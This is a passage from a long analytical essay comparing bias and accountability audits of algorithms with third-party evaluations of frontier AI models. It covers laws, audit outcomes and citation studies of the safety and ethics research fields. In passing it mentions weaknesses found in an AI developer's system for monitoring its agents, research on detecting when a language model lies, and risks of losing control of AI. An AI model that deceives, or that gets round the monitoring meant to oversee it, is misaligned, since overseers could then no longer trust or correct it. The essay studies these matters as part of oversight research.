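The Act requires platforms to assess their algorithms but doesn't prescribe a method. Terzis and colleagues feared that accounting firms would fill the gap with standard procedures and squeeze out the more ambitious methods that academics had developed. As they predicted, large accounting firms got most of the work, writing most of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. That doesn't prove that the audits are poor. But while an accountant can readily check that a platform has a procedure for assessing risks to teenagers, finding out whether its recommendations make teenagers ill takes research.

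The Act also lets regulators approve independent researchers to study a particular risk. The platform must then supply the data they need or an effective alternative. These researchers don't depend on the platform to hire them.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risk". A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets the law in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

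Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing by their own staff. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched early and publicly for a suitable evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

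Both exceptions are reasonable and could become routine, because developers now release several models a year, many of them variations on an earlier one, and few outside groups can do this kind of test. The first exception permits choices like METR's decision to test GPT-5.6 Sol but not Terra.

The code also covers the period after release. Signatories should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked for the year before.

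### Illinois

California and New York already require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that these laws rely mainly on self-reporting by developers. Illinois added an outside check when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026.

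*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

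The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and examines its internal controls. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer publishes a redacted copy with a summary, and sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Auditors will therefore mostly check whether developers follow the frameworks they wrote themselves. A developer that sets a lenient threshold and respects it could get a clean report, while a stricter one that misses its own target might not. An auditor could still do a great deal of good by finding that a company ignores its framework, since outsiders can rarely see this.

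The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few candidates meet both requirements. Most accounting firms know the standards but have not tested frontier models, while METR and Apollo Research know the models but work in a field that, as Cotra warned, has not settled how to measure loss-of-control risk. Unless someone writes the missing standards before 2028, the first auditors will devise their own.

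The auditor must also be independent of the developer. It isn't clear whether this would rule out Accenture, which earns fees from Anthropic and sells services built on its models, or METR, which accepts free tokens. OpenAI endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Trump administration opposes state laws on AI developers, so the law could face a challenge before any auditor starts work.

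The Act covers only catastrophic risks. According to Levi and colleagues, a risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet that threshold. New York City's law has the opposite gap, since a bias audit could find no problems with an employer's model that someone could also use to break into a bank.

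### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

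This structure resembles the one banks and listed companies use. It has an advantage over most frontier evaluation so far because the auditor reports to directors who can order a change. But Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the reports, and the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The original text had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to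 ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the December deadline with the evaluators they already have. The commitment may require more of Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, and SpaceX.

| Rule | What it covers | What the public gets | Largest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
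| Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools in New York City | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | $1,500 per violation, with each day of use a separate violation | In force since 2023 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Audit report and the platform's answer, less confidential parts | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | In force, with yearly audits |
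| EU code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | None in the code; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | In use, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Redacted audit report and summary | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
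| White House accord | Six signatories | No stated duty to publish | None | Auditors due by December 31 |

An Illinois fine of $3 million looks small for the industry, at 1.5% of what Anthropic plans to spend on its work with Accenture in an average year. A modest audit would still cost less than the fine. METR's recent assessment at Anthropic took about 140 person-days, and one of that length would cost roughly $225,000 to $325,000 in pay at METR's advertised salaries. A developer would therefore save little by skipping the audit, but it would have a reason to buy a small one.

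### Most employers posted nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check how 391 New York employers were following Local Law 144. The students searched the employers' public information as a job applicant would, and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The study can't show whether 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it doesn't use such tools, because it has decided that its tools fall outside the narrow definition, or because it is ignoring the law. An outside observer can't tell these cases apart, which is what the title means. The researchers blame the law's design, which lets employers judge whether they are covered and doesn't require them to record that judgement.

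Almost all of the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using them, or found a reason to think themselves exempt, and so never published. The published audits don't show which explanation is right, so they can't establish whether the law is working.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who said that most companies considered their tools exempt. They also said that auditors struggled to get data from employers and the tools' vendors, even though the law assumed auditors would have it.

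The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, could go further than the students because it could examine the city's own enforcement. Its review, published in December 2025, covered the two years to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

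Complaints were a poor way to find violations. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. Rejected applicants who received no notice also have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

The 17 cases are potential violations, so they don't establish how many of the students' 373 silent employers were breaking the law. But the city missed most of the potential violations that a more careful review of the same websites could find, so an employer deciding whether to comply in 2024 would have had little reason to fear enforcement.

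### What happened to the companies in *Gender Shades*

No law required a response to *Gender Shades*, but the companies it named changed their products within months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) investigated how much the products had changed and whether the audit was the reason.

Buolamwini and Gebru had given the companies their results before publication, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs of members of parliament through the current products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

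| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |

By 2018, all three companies named in the Gender Shades audit had released new versions of their products. Microsoft's earlier version had misclassified about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women, and the new version misclassified about four. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

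This is some of the best evidence that a public audit can change a product, but it is not proof. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether those two had also been improving. If Kairos's error rate for darker-skinned women had started at 45%, for example, it would have halved over the year, about the same proportional drop as IBM's. Five companies are also too few to rule out that the named ones had more resources or were quicker to update.

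IBM cut its error rate for darker-skinned men by 95%, from 12.0% to 0.6%, but only halved the rate for darker-skinned women, the group *Gender Shades* had drawn most attention to. This improvement is less targeted than one might expect from a response to the audit, and a company could have achieved it by retraining its model on more varied photographs for its own reasons. It is less likely that all three companies did so at the same time, and I would give the timing more weight than the pattern.

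The retest used the same 1,270 photographs as the original test. A company that knew the test set could have tuned its product to those official portraits of politicians, improving its results on them more than on ordinary photographs. Using new faces would have guarded against this but made the two years' results harder to compare.

Amazon disputed the results, arguing among other things that the test didn't reflect how customers should use its product. In June 2020 it stopped selling face recognition to the police for a year, IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police forces until there was a national law. These decisions affected far more people than a lower error rate would have. They came within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, when protests put companies under intense pressure over policing. The audits gave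 campaigners numbers to use, but the protests probably decided the timing.

### Responses to frontier evaluations

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, is the closest thing to a record of what frontier evaluations achieve. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, argued two years earlier that auditors need more than black-box access.

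Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. To find those a company might be expected to act on, the researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

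For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 findings, or 86%.

Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

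The remaining 25 findings are fairly convincing because the strict definition counts only cases where the company itself connected the change to the outsiders' work. But it also makes the 154 hard to interpret, because a company can fix a flaw without announcing it. It may have good reasons for this, since describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true rate of response would be 57% instead of 14%, and the study's figures would be the same. Wright and colleagues had the same problem with employers that posted nothing.

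Public credit can also overstate an outside evaluator's influence. A company may thank an evaluator for a problem that its own staff had already found, or cite an evaluation as the reason for a safeguard it was going to add anyway.

The report found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to findings. That is a serious criticism even if many respond in private, because outsiders who can't see a response can't check whether it worked. Casper and colleagues compared evaluators with overseers of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up. The Digital Services Act already has a version of the response rule, a one-month deadline for answering an auditor.

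### How findings lead to changes

Publicity worked on face classifiers under favourable conditions. The finding was easy to understand, customers could choose a competitor, and anyone could repeat the test a year later. Frontier evaluators rarely have all three advantages. Unlike a face classifier's errors, a model's reported ability to work for 11 hours on a hard software task, or to find flaws in a network, is a selling point as well as a danger.

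Frontier evaluators have relied more on influence inside the company. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and OpenAI could repair them without a public argument. Anthropic corrected parts of its February 2026 risk report after METR reviewed it. It is very hard to measure whether such work prevents harm, because a prevented harm never happens and the company controls most of the records.

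Accountability auditors have also used this route, sometimes with clearer results. HireVue changed how it scored short answers after analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit. After Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial bias in software for choosing patients, they contacted its manufacturer, which confirmed the bias by repeating the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the company then tried predicting health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This was an experiment with a revised model, and it didn't measure how many patients later got better care. The outside researchers already had their evidence when they contacted the company, so its cooperation was helpful but not essential.

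Legal duties have the weakest record so far, mainly because the one law that researchers have studied closely let employers exempt themselves and left enforcement to a department that received two complaints in two years. Compulsory audits may still work under laws such as the Digital Services Act, which has larger penalties and a regulator willing to use them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, the social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. That case doesn't show that Article 37, the Act's audit requirement, works, because the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit.

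The best evidence about compulsory audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues cite it in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which compares auditing in nine industries. Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. They then assigned auditors to a random group of plants instead of letting the plants choose, paid these auditors from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

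Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so we can conclude that the change in auditing caused the cleaner air. No one can make as strong a claim about *Gender Shades* or METR. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assigning auditors to plants, paying them from a central fund or repeating their measurements mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. Still, all five AI rules let companies choose their own auditors, as the system that failed in Gujarat did.

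Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to the models' internals. They would leave black-box tests and reviews of governance and security to private auditors under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The estimate is rough because their case studies describe who does the auditing in each industry and don't measure how well it works, but even its low end is several times the size of METR.

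A study like *Actionable Auditing* on frontier models would settle some of these questions. Evaluators would test models from several companies, publish findings that name only some of those companies, then retest all the models after a fixed period and compare the two groups. They would need permission to test unreleased models, and developers replace released models so quickly that one might be gone before the retest.

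## Do the two groups cite and work with one another?

Evaluators would need to know about Raji and Buolamwini's retest before they could repeat it on frontier models. Nobody records what each group reads, but reference lists show whom they cite, and researchers have counted who writes with whom and where they publish. Most of these counts cover the wider fields of AI safety, which includes frontier evaluators, and AI ethics, where most accountability auditors publish.

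### Who writes with whom

The main evidence on co-authorship comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, one was on secure machine learning, and two were ethics conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

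They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing". They kept the papers that used at least one keyword and had a language model remove those that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords and were counted as pure safety, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and were counted as pure ethics, and 609 used both.

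Roytburg and Miller then built a network of 4,564 authors, leaving out people with only one paper and linking any two who had written a paper together. In a separate network, they linked any two papers that shared an author. Homophily, the share of links that stay within one group, was 83.1% among authors and 71.2% among papers. The two groups have similar numbers of links, so if people chose their co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would stay within a group.

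They also measured how many steps separate people. Co-authors are one step apart, co-authors of co-authors are two steps apart, and so on. The table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To judge whether 16.9% is low, Roytburg and Miller reassigned the labels at random, without changing the network, and repeated the count. With random labels, 21.5% of the pairs were connected within five steps. They concluded that the divide between the fields goes beyond public quarrels and can be measured in who works together.

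Some figures in the table fit this conclusion less well. Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs is small enough to be due to chance.

### Problems with the 83% figure

About half of the repeat authors (2,328 of 4,564) counted as mixed, but a mixed author doesn't necessarily work in both fields. Someone with ten fairness papers counts as mixed if one of them mentions interpretability. The safety list also includes the words "testing" and "validation", which many bias papers could use.

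Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of links in the network connect authors in the same group, even though half the authors are mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. Both figures are lower than the overall 83.1% because a link between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total. For example, 1,000 links within safety, 773 within ethics and 361 between them would produce all three percentages. This calculation has no separate category for links to mixed authors.

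Roytburg and Miller seem to have put each mixed author in the group that person's papers leaned towards, though they don't explain this step. They can't simply have dropped the mixed authors, because every co-authorship between the two groups must involve at least one of them. A paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to be a pure safety paper and a pure ethics paper at once, which is impossible.

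This makes the homophily figure partly circular, because the papers that link two authors also help to decide their labels. Suppose two people write a fairness paper together and one other paper each. The shared paper is half of each person's record and moves both their labels towards ethics. Co-authors will therefore tend to have matching labels even if they have no preference for their own side. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the chance baseline, so the comparison overstates the divide.

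The 21.5% benchmark for pairs within five steps is also too high. If Roytburg and Miller had shuffled labels only among the 1,233 pure safety authors and the 1,003 pure ethics authors, the expected figure would be the average over all pairs of these authors, which works out from the table at about 18.6%. The higher benchmark suggests that the shuffle included mixed authors, who have probably written more papers and know more people. Measured against 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

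In a network that links papers with a shared author, 46.5% of safety papers' links go to other safety papers, and slightly more than half go to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of people who write both kinds.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero, both in the real network and with shuffled labels.

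The study is reasonable evidence that researchers in the two fields collaborate in partly separate circles, but the 83% figure probably makes the divide look much wider than it is. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citation because citations are a noisy sign of influence, while writing a paper together takes real engagement. They acknowledge that people who never write together may still read one another's work.

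### How much of this is about auditors?

Few people in the network do audits. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, checked Roytburg and Miller's labels while investigating whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. They found 4,317 of the same papers in their own collection and had a different language model classify them. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's model had labeled safety, the new model classified only 27.3% as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It classified nearly a third as work on the reliability of ordinary models, and another third as general machine learning. The two sets of labels matched much more often on ethics, at 81.1%.

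Silva and Oduro point out that neither definition of safety is wrong. Roytburg and Miller use an older, broader one that includes work such as making an image classifier reliable on unusual pictures. But most of the people on the safety side of their network do work that has little in common with METR's.

Silva and Oduro's own collection is more relevant. They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using only titles and abstracts, and sorted the safety and ethics papers by topic.

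| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Appeared at machine-learning or language conferences | 97.1% | 65.8% |
| Mainly about auditing | 13 | 178 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use an audit as evidence | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Another 11 safety papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, bringing the total clearly on the frontier evaluators' subject to 24 in six years. Silva and Oduro's collection leaves out workshops, preprints and organisations' own reports, so its shortage of papers on catastrophic risks doesn't show, as they suggest, that the field neglects the dangers it uses to justify itself. When Belfer Center researchers looked for evaluation reports instead of conference papers, they found 449 in less than three and a half years.

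Safety papers on auditing come closest to the other tradition's concerns. Six of the 13 mention harm to people, compared with 2% of safety papers on interpretability, the largest topic. The sample is very small, but it suggests that safety researchers who work on auditing are more likely than their colleagues to think about the people a system affects.

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the classification put most work on social bias under ethics. They also found papers showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. AI companies use such filters as safety measures, but the researchers who found the harm presented it as an ethics problem, so a safety researcher who read only safety papers could miss it.

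The two papers that define an AI audit for each tradition share no authors or institutions, a small indication that auditors in the two groups work separately. Birhane and colleagues are five people from universities, the Mozilla Foundation and the research institute Data & Society, and Brundage and colleagues are 48 people from METR, Apollo Research and more than two dozen other institutions. The separation isn't complete, since one of the 48, A. Feder Cooper, also co-wrote a review of FAccT's first four years.

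### Where each side publishes

Accountability auditors mostly publish at academic conferences. *Gender Shades* appeared at the first FAccT, and the retest at AIES. But only 95 of the 341 academic audits that Birhane and colleagues found (28%) came from those two conferences. The rest came from conferences on web research, social computing, language processing and other subjects. Their search left out general science journals, so it would have missed Obermeyer's study of hospital software, which appeared in *Science*.

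The tradition also extends beyond computing. Lawyers discuss algorithm audits in law reviews, and journalists carry out their own. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica tested software that American courts used to predict reoffending and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Birhane and colleagues count universities, journalism, civil society and law firms as separate domains of auditing.

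Frontier evaluators mostly publish online, without waiting for a conference. METR and Apollo Research put reports on their own websites. Some of their results, such as Apollo's tests of o1, appear in system cards, the documents that companies issue with new models. Longer papers usually come out as preprints, which researchers post before or instead of peer review.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) ran into this difference when they compared the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they downloaded the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, 1,770 papers in all. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they combined 383 safety papers from an earlier review with another 1,397 from the lists of 35 organisations, including METR, and some individual researchers. They left out blog posts because these usually lack the catalogue information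 such a study needs, although they note that safety researchers often discuss their newest work there.

A count of citations or co-authors based on conference records will cover most of what accountability auditors write but little of what frontier evaluators write. Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's larger collection leaves out whatever the evaluators took from one another's posts.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They argue that it sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading the forums' safety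 papers. Such a student could become a competent safety researcher without reading any FAccT papers.

That is an illustration, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in the same depth, so they can't show that safety researchers are more closed than others. Ethics researchers have their own conferences and could also read mainly one another. The safety side is distinctive because so much of its discussion happens outside academic publishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that safety researchers left behind academia's burdens, and perhaps some of its strengths, when they built their own intellectual world.

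Work from outside does reach the forums. Someone posted a link on LessWrong, the best-known of them, to Ahmed and colleagues' study of the community. It drew three comments, none of which discussed the paper's argument. One reader complained that the introduction was hard to read and didn't make its main point clear, the person who posted the link replied that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. This is only one post, so it proves little about how the community responds to outside work.

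### Who cites whom

A reference list at least shows which works an author thought worth naming. Shevlane and colleagues, whose 2023 paper gave frontier evaluation much of its vocabulary, cite 49 works. By a hand count, five clearly come from the accountability tradition:

- a proposal for "model cards", short documents that describe a model and its limits;
- a framework for auditing algorithms inside companies;
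- an argument that many AI systems in use simply don't work;
- a design for a system of outside audits;
- a study of how safety engineering could apply to machine learning.

Two more are borderline, one on how to audit language models and one on harms from systems that act more independently. The share is 10% to 14%, depending on how one classifies them.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote the first four works on the list, so the founding paper of frontier evaluation drew on bias auditing largely through one researcher and her co-authors. The ideas it took were mainly about how to document systems and organise audits. The paper's 49 references don't include *Gender Shades* or its retest, which Raji also co-wrote.

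This is one paper, and another reader might classify a few of its references differently. The 10% figure is also not obviously low, because Shevlane and colleagues were writing about extreme risks. A paper on bias in hiring software would likewise have little reason to cite work on models that copy themselves.

A fair count in the other direction is harder because much of the accountability tradition's best-known writing is older than frontier evaluation. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 study of the auditing field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, came out before Shevlane and colleagues named dangerous-capability evaluations. Birhane and colleagues' collection of audits also ends in 2022.

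Silva and Oduro's paper is recent enough to cite frontier safety work. About 11 of its 43 references, a quarter of the list, are to safety research or companies' safety policies, including METR's comparison of those policies and Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. But the paper is about the relation between the fields, so it could hardly avoid citing both. Silva and Oduro also cite much of this work to establish what the safety field counts as a danger, and then criticise that view. In a citation count, these references look the same as references to a borrowed method.

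Manheim and colleagues, writing in 2024 mainly out of concern for safety, engage more closely with the other side. They cite Shevlane and colleagues and a paper from Apollo Research alongside Raji, Birhane and *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and describe safety auditing as the "less well developed" of the two fields. On a question within the accountability tradition, they prefer Raji's later proposal for outside audits to her earlier framework for internal ones.

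Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields work in parallel, one may "rediscover" ideas the other already has, without citing them. They describe this as a risk and don't count cases. Evaluation awareness is one possible example, since accountability auditors were hiding their tests from platforms long before frontier evaluators began to study it. The similarity doesn't show that frontier evaluators failed to cite earlier audits, because the problem is also familiar from psychology and car-emissions testing.

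Some newer research treats the two kinds of test as versions of one problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in late November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how an auditor's results depend on access to a model's internals, the number of questions the auditor can ask and the size of the program that analyses the answers. They simulated three audits. The first was a standard bias audit, which estimated the gap between two groups in the predictions of small classifiers. The second was designed to detect a developer secretly swapping a classifier's answers, and the third to detect when a large language model was lying.

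For the bias audit, more questions and a larger program helped more than deeper access. For catching swapped answers, access was decisive. For detecting lies, the first look at the model's internal activity produced most of the improvement. These results agree with *Gender Shades*, which needed only outputs, and with the frontier evaluators' case for looking inside models. The simulations are simple, especially the bias audit, whose classifiers had only five inputs, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to a commercial hiring tool.

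Goyal and colleagues cite research on both fairness audits and deception in language models. Daniel Ho, one of the co-authors, also wrote a 2022 paper with Raji that proposed a design for outside audits. Shevlane and colleagues cited that paper in 2023.

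## Why do they so rarely meet?

Samuel Marks, like Daniel Ho, has worked on both subjects. He helped to shrink racial and gender gaps in hiring models by editing their internal activity, and he works at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. One person can evidently care about both kinds of harm, so something else must explain the gap between the groups.

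The two groups examine different organisations and need different things from them. Publicity can work against a hostile company, but an embedded evaluator can't start work without a willing one. The evidence for these two causes is better than the evidence for distrust, which observers usually blame. Distrust is common, but most of the evidence for it comes from public quarrels between critics and chief executives, and little of it concerns auditors. Training and doubt about whether audits do any good also play a part. Government decisions in 2025 came too late to cause the gap, though they have probably made it harder to close.

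### Different fears

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers look for social inequalities that the system has reproduced. Specifying a goal better is an engineering task, but an unjust use of software may call for a new law or for abandoning the software.

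METR says it does its work because humanity could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than people and have goals that conflict with human goals. Once the danger was obvious, events might move too fast for anyone to respond, so METR wants warnings backed by evidence beforehand. An accountability auditor seldom has to argue that a harm is possible, because employers were rejecting applicants for their names long before they used software.

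Bias auditors and frontier AI evaluators disagree about how much an unprecedented harm should count. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If the danger is 10%, a safety measure that removes a hundredth of it saves 8 million lives on average (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01), and almost no audit of hiring software could do as much good. The same measure saves 80 lives on average if the danger is one in a million.

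There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which figure is closer to the truth. A sceptic can object that such arithmetic would justify nearly any expense if the guess were raised high enough. A frontier evaluator can answer that engineers analysed how nuclear reactors might fail before any had melted down, and that waiting for a record would mean waiting for a catastrophe. Each has identified a real weakness in the other's position, and no test can prove either of them wrong.

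This disagreement explains why the groups run different tests, but it's a weaker reason for them to avoid each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does today can also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, software that fills the news with falsehoods might leave a country less able to respond to a pandemic. The paper offers possible mechanisms without estimating how likely they are, but anyone who finds one of them plausible has a reason to read the other group's work.

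### The argument of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Constantin reports that Coxon's post passed 150 million views. Several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed him, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who headed ARC when METR began there, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Within days Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had joined calls to slow AI development.

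Critics of the companies were unimpressed by the executives' warnings of extinction. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) noted that the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid known harms. *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) discussed the debate alongside the pollution and energy costs that data centres bring to Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. It cited a poll in which about 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

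Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, is the best-known of these critics. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she calls claims of existential risk overblown. In her account, AI executives market unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

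Recent events partly support her view. Two days before the interview, six companies had signed the White House accord, which is not legally binding. But OpenAI had also endorsed the Illinois law that makes outside audits compulsory. A company that wanted only to escape oversight would have had little reason to endorse that law, unless it expected the audits to be easy.

Gebru mainly criticizes executives and investors, not the people who run the tests. The present harms raised most often in this argument were also seldom ones that bias auditors measure. Lennard wrote about data centres and weapons. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick, who belongs to neither camp, said he worries about jobs and schools. If legislators had set aside extinction risk that autumn and turned to Mollick's concerns, they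 might still have put off dealing with hiring discrimination.

### Effective altruism and distrust

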